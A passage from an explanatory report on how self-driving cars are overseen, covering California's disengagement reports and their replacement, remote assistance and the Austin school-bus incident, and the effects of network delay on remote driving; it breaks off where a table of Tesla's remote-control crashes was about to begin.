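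The early reports also gave reaction times. Dixit and colleagues found a mean of 0.83 seconds for 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds for 487 at Mercedes-Benz. Other companies gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second", which they could not use in their analysis. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds from three studies and notes that reaction times appeared only in the reports for 2015 to 2017.

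These times are less than a third of the 2.72-second average in the review by Zhang and colleagues. Trained drivers with their hands near the wheel probably react faster than volunteers, some of whom were holding a phone. But the Californian times were measured from when the car alerted the driver to a failure, so they don't cover errors that triggered no alert.

As in the laboratory studies, some reactions were much slower than the average. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean. Since reaction times cannot be negative, some drivers must have taken much longer than average. Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles. They attribute this to drivers' growing trust in the cars, which would fit the laboratory evidence on reliable automation.

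### Why miles per disengagement is a poor measure

Journalists and campaigners often divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and ranked the results. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranked Waymo first, with 29,945 miles per disengagement, and Cruise second, with 28,520. Consumer Watchdog cited a drop in Nuro's miles per disengagement, from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, to question Nuro's planned robotaxi service with Uber and Lucid.

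A fall like Nuro's could mean that the software got worse, or that the company moved to harder streets, tested new features or told its drivers to be more careful. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that some drivers take over more readily than others, and that disengagements may become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the system has not changed.

Suppose two drivers supervise identical cars that each make one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. One driver is cautious and the other complacent.

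| | Cautious driver | Complacent driver |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors corrected | 99% | 80% |
| Precautionary takeovers | One every 1,000 miles | One every 5,000 miles |
| Miles per disengagement | About 910 | About 3,570 |
| Miles per crash from a missed error | 1 million | 50,000 |

The complacent driver's car looks almost four times better, although it runs the same software and crashes 20 times as often. A driver who fell asleep would produce no manual disengagements before the crash. These numbers are invented, but precautionary takeovers are common in real data. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements because they were uncomfortable with what the car was doing or did not trust it enough.

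Ranking companies by this measure also gives them a reason to discourage takeovers or to drive easy miles. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which released the figures for the year to November 2025, described the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### What replaced the reports

California abolished disengagement reports in rules that its DMV announced on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers.

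The California DMV instead requires test companies to report each month every time a driver took over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the automated driving system from driving reliably. The reports must give the time, place and cause of each takeover, and they start 120 days after the rules take effect. A company must report a takeover even if its own simulated replay showed no crash.

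The new reports should contain fewer trivial events, but they may also miss some takeovers that prevented a crash. For example, if a safety driver corrected one of the Avride cars' sideways errors, the system would have appeared to be working normally. A company might call the error a malfunction or merely a poor decision. The form's category for software issues suggests that at least some of these errors count.

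The rules do not require companies to report simulated outcomes either, so a company with figures like Waymo's can keep them private. Companies must also report hard braking by the ADS in test cars on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more, including what the software identified as the reason for braking. These reports may reveal cars that brake when nothing is in the way, but the requirement does not cover emergency stops by the safety driver.

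## Remote assistance: advising a car that drives itself

A driverless car has no safety driver to correct its mistakes, but it can request advice from a remote agent while its automated driving system (ADS) continues to drive. This works well when the car has detected a problem and has time to wait for an answer. It doesn't help with problems the ADS hasn't detected, and a wrong answer can make a car move when it was right to stop.

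### A request from start to finish

Suppose a removal lorry with its loading ramp down is blocking a robotaxi's lane on a narrow street. The robotaxi can only get past by crossing the centre line into the oncoming lane.

The ADS must first detect that it may need help. It then slows down or stops and sends a request. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of what might prompt a request from one of Aurora's self-driving lorries. The document is one of seven letters that companies sent to Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026. Motional says in its letter that its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during these exchanges. Waymo's cars may also send a request as an extra check when the ADS could confidently proceed without help.

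The agent receives the question along with a view of the scene. Zoox's agents, called TeleGuidance tacticians, can see what the ADS detects and what it plans to do. Motional's agents see through the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear anything inside the car. At Waymo, each agent handles only the types of request they have passed a test for, so the system looks for a free agent with the right certificate.

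While the agent studies the lorry, the ADS remains in control of the car and keeps reassessing the street. If the lorry's crew raises the ramp and drives off, the car can leave without waiting for the agent's reply. Waymo says its ADS resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers.

The agent may reply by giving information, granting permission or suggesting a path. Some of Waymo's requests are as simple as checking whether the car is empty or clean. For the lorry, the agent might approve the ADS's plan to cross the centre line or suggest a different path. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, agents approve or suggest moves outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, so a car may need permission for a manoeuvre it can plan itself.

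The ADS then checks the advice against what its sensors detect. If a van is coming the other way, the robotaxi should wait, even if the agent has approved the plan. Waymo describes a car that waited to follow an agent's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, and the agent suggested that it rejoin the road.

After replying, a Waymo agent returns to a pool to wait for the next request, which may come from a different car. If Motional's agents can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays where it stopped and the company may send someone to it.

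### Why advice comes too late to prevent a collision

Waymo says its requests for remote assistance are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance, which it leaves to the automated driving system. Zoox likewise says its agents are "not required to respond in real time to avoid a collision".

Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres, so transmitting a question and its answer takes roughly 0.3 seconds. The agent also needs time to look at the scene, understand the question and respond, and Waymo says only that the average total is "a matter of seconds". If it were five seconds, a car at 35 miles per hour would travel 78 metres before the answer arrived, more than four times the braking distance of a hard stop. The ADS should therefore brake for a detected danger without asking, and it has no reason to ask about a danger it hasn't detected.

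A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how a remote agent can help after a collision. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings. A schoolgirl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the car in front. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Hard braking from 17 miles per hour takes only about a second, so the car would have stopped before an agent could have read a question about the situation.

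A car's behaviour while it waits for help also affects safety. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, discusses this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He considers a system to be Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while awaiting help, and contrasts this with a car that would simply pause. He has also argued for years that SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for what counts. Without one, a company could describe a car stopped in the middle of a junction as having reached safety.

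### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff on 3 February 2026. The table combines their letters with the latency figures that some later gave his office.

| Company | What agents may do | Location | Driving licence | Working hours | One-way latency | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks | Not given | The lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
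| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Michigan | US | Just under 7 hours of active work | Usually 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Not stated in its letter |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths, direct the car to move or stop | Nevada | US, except for a few agents whose disabilities prevent them from getting one | Not given | 300 ms from the car; 80 ms to it | The car moves to or stays in a safe position and stops |
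| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US, sites not named | US | Not given | 200 ms | The car comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, send short commands | Texas and California | US, held for at least 3 years | About 7.5 hours of active work | Not given | Not stated in its letter |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 9-hour shifts, some overnight | Median 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (abroad) | The car finds a place to pull over |
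| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | US, sites not named | Valid licence | Not given | 333 ms at worst | The ADS can pull over by itself |

Tesla's staff can also take direct control at low speed as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. In February, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

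Zoox says its agents are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request, and Nuro says its agents support vehicles that encounter uncertainty. Both companies also describe their agents as monitoring or supervising vehicles, but neither promises that an agent will notice trouble unprompted, so neither claims to provide remote supervision.

The companies' training differs in length and in how closely it resembles the job. Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's recruits start with simulations and must pass a test before they advise real vehicles. They first advise vehicles away from public roads, then on public roads under supervision. Waymo's trainees answer questions about recordings of real events, and all its agents must requalify every six months.

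Aurora's 12-hour shifts stand out, especially compared with May Mobility's rule that agents take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. An agent who waits for requests needs less sustained attention than a safety driver, because the system alerts the agent to each request. But an agent near the end of a night shift may still be tired and misread a scene that would be clear to someone rested. Aurora gives its agents fatigue training and time off for fatigue, and Waymo lets agents log out whenever they need a break. The letters contain no figures on whether agents make more errors late in a shift.

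### The missing figures on how often agents help

All seven companies withheld this figure, and Waymo called it a trade secret. Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of the ADS, because most requests resolve themselves. It said that software improvements had "materially reduced" the number per mile. May Mobility objected that companies don't measure these sessions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead.

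These objections have some merit. As with California's disengagement reports, a low number of requests could come from a capable ADS or from one that seldom detects when it needs help. A car that requests help with every ambiguous school bus encounter may be safer than one that never does. But these objections are a reason to publish more detail, such as the share of answers that were wrong and what the car did next.

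Some companies already collect such information. Waymo measures whether its agents' answers are correct and how long they take. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that agents could have handled better and turns them into training simulations.

Motional was the only company to describe a change in what its agents do. In 2022, about 90% of their work involved getting cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 this had fallen to about 6%. Motional credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. The percentages don't show whether its cars need less help overall, because the share would fall if the cars needed less help with obstacles but also if they needed more help with other problems.

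### Overseas staff, licences and latency

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. About half of its agents work in two cities in the Philippines. Markey's office argued that distance makes delays and interruptions more likely, and that the work may fall under foreign laws instead of American cybersecurity and data-protection rules.

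Waymo had already argued in its letter that the route through the network matters more than distance. Its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart yet have the same latency. Markey's office replied that, by Waymo's own figures, latency is two-thirds higher abroad, at 250 milliseconds instead of 150.

Those figures do show slower connections, but the difference is small for this kind of work. A question and answer would take about 0.2 seconds longer through the Philippines, in an exchange that already lasts several seconds. The extra delay would barely affect a car waiting behind a lorry. If the car is still moving, the scene can change before the answer arrives, so the ADS has to recheck the advice no matter where the agent is.

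The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* points out that someone could attack the link between a car and an agent in Kansas just as they could attack a link to an agent overseas, so the argument about hacking is also weaker than it looks. American authorities might still find it harder to investigate or enforce security rules at a foreign site. Waymo says it encrypts communications, bans personal devices from the operations floor and limits each agent's account to tasks the agent has passed a test for.

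Waymo's overseas agents need a licence recognised by the Philippine authorities but not an American one. Markey's office argued that passing a foreign test is no substitute for learning American traffic law. Waymo had already said in its February letter that it trains these agents in local road rules and requires good English, a clean driving record and a drug test. It reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police, for a team based entirely in the United States.

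A licence guarantees a minimum knowledge of the rules, but it doesn't test whether someone can correctly read a street scene on a screen in a few seconds. Waymo already measures whether agents answer correctly, and it could do much to settle the dispute by publishing how often agents at each site get the same type of question wrong.

Markey's office objected that average one-way latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and that each company seemed to have set its own limit. It cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that neither research nor any federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance. Delay matters less for remote assistance because the agent isn't using the picture to steer from moment to moment, and can correctly answer whether a road is closed from a picture that is half a second old.

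The office therefore misjudges what remote assistance is for when it worries about dangers that arise within tenths of a second. Its stronger point is that a car may not be able to pull over safely without guidance. A car that loses its link while stopped behind the lorry can stay there, but one that loses it in a junction has to get out by itself.

Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time between a car's request and the moment an agent begins to deal with it, but none of the letters gives a figure for this. Waymo's 150 milliseconds covers only the transmission of information, so a car with low latency could still wait a long time if every agent were busy.

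### What the 2025 audit covered

Waymo also defends its programme by citing an independent 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors examined training, working practices and cybersecurity, spent several days at a remote assistance centre, and considered whether agents were only assisting the cars or in effect driving them.

The auditors compared the programme with the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 industry guide to remote assistance. Interiano says Aurora led the guide's creation because the industry needed to distinguish advice from remote control. Under the guide, a remote agent may give information or advice but may not perform the driving task, and the ADS alone decides how to carry out a suggestion safely. The guide also covers training and how agents should respond to a request. Waymo says the audit confirmed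 that its policies and practices follow the guide. It also says it knows of no other company that has had such an audit.

This kind of audit is good evidence that a company has sensible procedures and that its staff follow them, at least while auditors are there. An outsider is more likely than the company's own managers to notice that agents skip a training step or have access to tools they shouldn't use. The conclusion that agents don't drive is also useful, because a company could otherwise describe remote driving as "assistance".

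But the audit, as Waymo describes it, doesn't show how often agents are wrong or how often the ADS acts on their mistakes. Watching agents at work wouldn't easily reveal this either. If auditors watched 1,000 answers and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet whose agents answered 100,000 requests a week would receive about 300 wrong answers a week. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo doesn't publish its own.

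Following the guide also offers little protection against wrong facts. An agent who wrongly tells a car that a road is open has still followed the guide, because the agent supplied information and left the driving to the ADS.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

The companies say their cars will not act on unsafe advice. Aurora's ADS would not accept an unsafe recommendation, and Nuro's is designed to override remote input that could create a risk. Waymo says that before every software release it tests its system's ability to refuse unsafe paths. Tesla describes limits on remote commands, such as checks on the connection and the vehicle's health before the car accepts a command.

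An incident involving a school bus in Austin, Texas, tested this claim. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account published on 3 March, reports that at about 7.55 a.m. on a clear, dry morning, the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching from either direction on such a road to stop.

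An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

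The ADS was right to stop, but asking for help made the outcome worse. If no one had answered, the car might well have stayed where it was until the bus moved on.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The NTSB doesn't say what licence the agent held, but the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff was not the cause. A slow connection probably wasn't the cause either. The stop arms were still out when the Waymo passed the bus, so images a few tenths of a second old should have shown them too. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, misread the question, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

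### Why a wrong fact is harder to reject than a blocked path

When an agent draws a path through a parked car, the ADS can compare the path with the positions its sensors have measured and reject it, whatever the agent's reason for suggesting it. This check works because the agent's advice and the sensors' measurements are separate sources of information about the same space.

A factual question is different because the ADS sends it when its own sensor data may not be enough to answer it, such as when it can't reliably tell whether a bus's signals are on. The ADS then relies on the remote assistant's "No", and its sensors may detect no physical problem with the resulting path. In Austin, the lane past the bus was evidently clear enough for other cars to use.

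A little probability shows how much weight an answer can carry. Suppose agents answer this type of question correctly 99% of the time. An ADS that combined the answer with its own evidence in the standard way would calculate:

odds that the signals are on, after a "No" = odds before × (chance of "No" if they are on ÷ chance of "No" if they are off)

If the ADS had estimated a 60% chance that the signals were on, a "No" would have cut that to about 1.5%. Even a 99% estimate would have fallen to 50%. An ADS that weights good agents' answers by their past accuracy will therefore usually follow their rare mistakes. Waymo hasn't published how its software weights answers, so this calculation illustrates the problem but doesn't establish what happened in Austin.

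An ADS can also account for how much harm a wrong answer could do. Waiting behind a school bus causes a short delay, while passing it could kill a child. The software could accept a "Yes" from one agent but require two agents to agree on a "No". If each were wrong 1 time in 100 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1 time in 10,000. But two agents looking at the same unclear video are likely to make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller. The ADS could also wait until the bus had moved or its lights had stayed off for several seconds, whatever the agent said.

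The same problem arises at traffic lights. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a streetcar driver who has stopped at a junction, wrongly thinks the light has turned green, and hits someone crossing on a light vehicle such as a scooter. The driver's only mistake is about the colour of the light. With remote assistance, the assistant can make that mistake while the ADS moves the vehicle, so the ADS may start at the wrong moment even if it controls the vehicle perfectly.

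### The moped in San Francisco

Something close to this reportedly happened in San Francisco in January 2024. A Waymo waiting at a red light began to move forward before the light changed. The ADS detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car. Neither the rider nor the moped touched the Waymo, and nobody reported an injury. These details come from Waymo's own crash report, published by NHTSA (2024).

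Later commentary blamed a mistake by a remote agent. Waymo's report to the regulator doesn't mention one, so the evidence for the agent's role is weaker here than in Austin, where the NTSB recorded both the question and the answer.

If the later accounts are right, the ADS's checks did not reject the advice that it could go, but the ADS did respond to a moped its sensors could detect. That prevented a collision, but the rider still fell. Other road users react to a car that moves when it shouldn't, even if it stops in time.

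Poor coordination can also cause trouble, even when the remote agent answers the car correctly. In one incident, traffic cones confused a Waymo carrying a passenger, and the company sent roadside staff to help. Smith told a reporter he was surprised that nobody had commanded the car to stay put so that these staff could take over, according to Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*. He saw poor coordination between the car's software, the remote staff and the people on the ground. An agent who answers only the car's latest question may not realise that a colleague is walking towards the car.

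### What investigators have established since Austin

Waymo's cars have also passed stopped school buses because of a software fault, so investigators have to separate the fault's effects from those of remote assistants' wrong answers. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and Waymo recalled its software that December.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars give way to certain vehicles, including buses, and try not to obstruct them. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the automated driving system predicted other vehicles' movements. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all from before mid-November, and had updated every affected car by 17 November.

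The wrong answer in Austin came almost two months later. The update programmed the ADS to stay stopped for a bus with its signals on, but that doesn't help if an agent tells the ADS that the signals are off. A company could fix the software fault completely and its cars could still pass buses because an agent gave them wrong information.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA intends to find out what caused them. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo has said publicly how many involved a remote agent.

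Waymo responded that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta relied on witnesses.

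Koopman also roughly estimates that Waymo's record of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo's chief safety officer has said the opposite, in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Neither claim separates software errors from wrong advice, although the remedies differ, since better agents would not have fixed the August software. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars. They would have had a chance to correct either type of error.

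The NTSB has not announced a probable cause. In September 2026, its page on the case still showed the preliminary account from March. CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027. Koopman expects 12 to 24 months. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them.

### How wrong advice comes to light

Markey had asked the companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo refused to answer in a letter dated 17 February, saying the information was confidential. The wrong answer in Austin came five weeks before that letter, and the public learned of it from the NTSB two weeks after the letter.

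May Mobility and Zoox referred Markey to the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. These reports would miss many cases of wrong advice, because an incident without a crash, like the one involving the Waymo in Austin, could go unreported. A report may also leave out the remote agent's role, as Waymo's account of the moped rider's fall did if the later commentary is correct.

Regulators can demand details about remote assistance that the public doesn't see. In its inquiry into the Santa Monica crash, NHTSA asked Waymo when each car involved in an incident had requested remote help, where the agent was and how much latency there was. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's response.

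## Remote driving: steering and braking over a network

Unlike a remote agent, a remote driver controls the car, within limits set by its makers. The driver sees the road only through cameras and after a slight delay, and there is a further delay before the car responds. These limitations matter much less at walking pace than in moving traffic, which is why some companies allow remote driving only to rescue stuck cars, while others base a service on it.

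### The loop from camera to brakes

When a traffic light ahead of a remotely driven car turns red, the car's cameras must first capture the change. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can delay this by up to 33 milliseconds. A computer in the car then compresses the video to fit a mobile connection, a modem sends it to the control station (the uplink), and the station decodes and displays it.

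The driver notices the red light, decides to stop and presses a brake pedal. The station sends the pedal's position to the car (the downlink), the car's computer checks the command, and the car brakes. The driver sees the car slow down only after new pictures reach the station.

A driver sitting in the car also has to react and wait for the brakes to bite. The network and the video equipment add the following:

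added delay = camera and encoding + uplink + decoding and display + downlink + checks in the car

Companies and researchers measure different parts of this loop. Glass-to-glass latency is the delay between the camera lens and the driver's screen. Round-trip time is how long a message takes to cross the network and return, and it may leave out delays in the cameras and the steering motor. The delay can also differ greatly between the two directions, as it does at Motional, so doubling a one-way figure may not give the round-trip time.

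A faster network cannot remove delays inside the car. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared a remote driver's steering inputs with the car's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The response lagged by up to 750 milliseconds, and the steering system accounted for much of the lag.

### Steady delay, changing delay and lost signal

With a steady delay, the car carries out every command a little late. The driver can learn to compensate by braking and steering earlier, as people do with a heavy vehicle that responds slowly.

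A changing delay is harder for a driver to learn than a steady one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports that earlier research found remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. An average can hide the variation. If 99% of messages take 90 milliseconds and 1% take a full second, the average is only about 99 milliseconds, but a car at 35 miles per hour travels nearly 16 metres during each slow one. The station can even out the video by holding each picture briefly before showing it, but this increases the average delay. The car should also discard commands that arrive too late, because an old steering command can be worse than none, as in the case of TuSimple's lorry.

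If the connection drops, the remote driver can do nothing, so the car has to detect the loss and respond by itself. Vay, a company that delivers hire cars by remote driving, fits its cars with a safety controller. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) explain that the fallback may restrict how the car drives or bring it to a minimal risk condition, for example when latency passes a set threshold. Hans works in Vay's operational safety department.

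At 35 miles per hour, a car that waits half a second before treating the signal as lost travels almost 8 metres with nobody controlling it. If it waits only a tenth of a second, it may stop in traffic for many harmless interruptions, and the car behind may hit it. A car with a working ADS can find a place to pull over, but a car without one may be able to do little more than brake in its lane.

### What the delay costs

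The extra distance a car travels is its speed multiplied by the delay.

| Speed | 100 ms | 300 ms | 750 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 10 mph | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 3.4 m |
| 35 mph | 1.6 m | 4.7 m | 11.7 m |
| 65 mph | 2.9 m | 8.7 m | 21.8 m |

A short network delay can cause a crash by adding a few metres to the stopping distance. In the earlier example of a van 50 metres ahead, a driver travelling at 35 miles per hour braked after 2 seconds and stopped about a metre short of the van. A remote driver who reacted just as quickly, but with 300 milliseconds of added delay, would hit it at about 16 miles per hour.

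Delay also makes steering unstable. A driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel right, sees no response yet, and may turn it further. By the time the video shows the car moving right, it has gone too far, and the driver has to correct again. If the car weaves from side to side once every two seconds, a delay of 0.3 seconds makes each correction 15% of a cycle late. A delay of one second makes it half a cycle late, so the correction pushes the car further in the direction it is already going. The car also takes time to respond to the wheel, so steering becomes unstable at delays well below one second.

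### Is 300 milliseconds a limit?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based its warning about 300-millisecond delays in remote driving on Neumeier and colleagues (2019), which Hans and Adamy class as simulation research. A simulator can hold the delay at an exact value, which makes it good for testing whether delay alone harms driving. But the delay at which people start to drive worse in a simulator may differ from the delay at which they start to crash on a road, and either could change with speed.

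Markey's office discusses the 300-millisecond figure alongside the companies' one-way latencies without saying whether the figure is also one-way. Waymo's American one-way median of 150 milliseconds is half the supposed limit if the limit is one-way, but at the limit if it covers the round trip.

Newer work gives little support for a single threshold. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* considered its system safe below 20 kilometres per hour, about 12 miles per hour, despite steering delays of up to 750 milliseconds. It based this judgement on a short recording and did not compare drivers at different delays. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) used a testbed in which camera-based software kept a vehicle in its lane. As the title indicates, performance did not fall in proportion to the delay. This could mean that driving gets sharply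 worse beyond some delay, but a result from lane-keeping software cannot show where that point lies for a human driver.

A limit on distance would make more sense. A company that allowed delay to add at most a metre of travel could accept about 1,100 milliseconds of delay at 2 miles per hour, 220 at 10 and only 64 at 35. The metre is arbitrary, and a car squeezing past a parked lorry would need a much smaller allowance. The company would also need a separate limit on variation in delay, since a link could meet any of these figures on average and still freeze for a second.

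### What a remote driver cannot feel or see

A driver in a car can judge how hard to press the brake by feeling the car slow down, but a remote driver feels only what the control station imitates. Flat pictures also make distance and size harder to judge, particularly from an unfamiliar camera position, and the remote driver cannot lean forward to look around a parked van.

Vay designed its control station to replace some of this information. The driver has a road-car steering wheel and pedals, three screens showing the views to the front and both sides, and headphones that carry traffic noise from microphones outside the car. Lines on the screen show the car's planned path, with an extra metre marked on each side to leave room for hazards such as opening car doors. The display also shows the current latency and how strongly the car is accelerating or braking.

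Braking is still difficult. Hans and Adamy surveyed 19 Vay drivers, and 11 named it as a challenge. They also studied 2,644 kilometres of remote driving in Las Vegas, some of it with nobody in the car, and found 558 cases of harsh braking, or one every 4.7 kilometres. They counted any deceleration above 2.5 metres per second squared as harsh, which is well short of an emergency stop, so most cases were probably not near misses. When drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, they had usually been travelling faster than 12 miles per hour.

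Some drivers adapted by slowing down earlier. One with more than 1,000 kilometres of experience described releasing the accelerator "a few meters before I think I even have to brake". Drivers can do this for a stop line they see from a distance, but not for a child who runs out from between parked cars.

### Setting a path instead of steering

A remote operator can avoid some effects of delay by choosing a path and letting the car follow it. The car's computer makes the small steering corrections using onboard sensors, so they don't have to cross the network. A delayed picture therefore won't make the car weave, though it may still lead the operator to choose a bad path.

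*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a related design that compensates for the delay by guiding the vehicle along a predicted path. Nine people with an average age of 22 tried it in a simulator, each driving 11 tasks three times. The experimenters counted a run as invalid if the vehicle rolled over, left the road for 5 seconds or averaged less than 18 kilometres per hour. Results from the valid runs can show how well people drove without these failures, but not how often the failures happened.

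The drawback is that the path may go out of date. If a pedestrian steps onto it, either the car has to detect the pedestrian and stop, or the remote person has to notice and send a new command, with the usual delay. A car with a capable ADS can detect the pedestrian and stop by itself, and if the ADS can also reject the path, the arrangement amounts to remote assistance. A car that follows the path without checking for obstacles leaves that part of the driving task to the remote person, even if it steers smoothly.

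### Rescuing a stuck car and delivering a hire car

Aurora and May Mobility have ruled out remote driving by design. Interiano argues that because nobody can steer or brake an Aurora lorry from a distance, an outside attacker can't either. That is an advantage, but it also means Aurora can't move a stuck lorry unless the ADS drives it or someone goes to it.

Tesla accepts the risk to clear stranded cars sooner. According to its letter to Senator Markey, staff must first try every other option, including short forward and reverse nudges, and the ADS must grant them access. The letter gives two different conditions for taking control: in one passage the car must be moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and in another it must be stationary. The car then limits staff to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, hard braking stops it in less than 1.5 metres, and it has about a twelfth of the kinetic energy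 it would have at 35 miles per hour.

Waymo's tool for getting a stopped car onto the shoulder is much more restricted, because the car moves at only 2 miles per hour and at fixed steering angles. Moving 10 metres to get clear would take about 11 seconds, in which time traffic at 65 miles per hour covers more than 300 metres. The agent would have to be sure that approaching drivers had seen the car, but leaving it in the lane could be worse.

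Vay's remote drivers drive the cars themselves through Las Vegas traffic, on roads with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour. During the period Hans and Adamy studied, the drivers operated only in daylight, when there was no rain, snow or ice, and where the mobile connection was good enough. They also learned where the signal was likely to be weak.

| | Tesla | Waymo | Vay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Moving a stuck robotaxi | Clearing a lane on a fast road | Running a car-sharing service |
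| Speed | Up to 10 mph | 2 mph | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
| Person's control | Direct, within software limits | Forward movement at fixed steering angles | Steering, brake and accelerator |
| Public evidence | Five crashes; number of takeovers unknown | No use outside training by February 2026 | Interventions by safety drivers during training |

### Interventions during Vay's training

The best public data on remote driving in traffic come from Vay's trainees. Hans and Adamy examined 14,292 kilometres (about 8,900 miles) driven remotely by 25 trainees between August 2023 and December 2024, always with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers took control 183 times, or about once every 49 miles, because the remote driver had made a mistake or failed to react.

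In 104 of these interventions, the worst likely result was that another road user would have had to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or that the car would have broken a minor traffic rule. Only two involved a significant chance of a crash, one with minor damage to the car and one with more serious damage. That is one every 4,400 miles, but with just two events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 1,200 miles to one every 37,000.

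Interventions fell steeply over a driver's first 400 kilometres and levelled off after 400 to 500. Practice is probably the main reason, but if weaker trainees left early, that would also have lowered the figures for experienced drivers.

These figures probably overstate the errors of Vay's qualified drivers, because the study covered only people within their first 800 kilometres. But they understate the risk of remote driving as a whole, because Hans and Adamy excluded interventions caused by technical failures, such as a frozen picture or a lost connection, from the 183.

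### Tesla's five crashes under remote control

Tesla's reports to NHTSA describe crashes that happened while someone was driving the car remotely. Tesla had these descriptions redacted until May 2026. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) counted five such crashes by October. For each crash, the table also shows how far the car would travel in 300 milliseconds at its reported speed.

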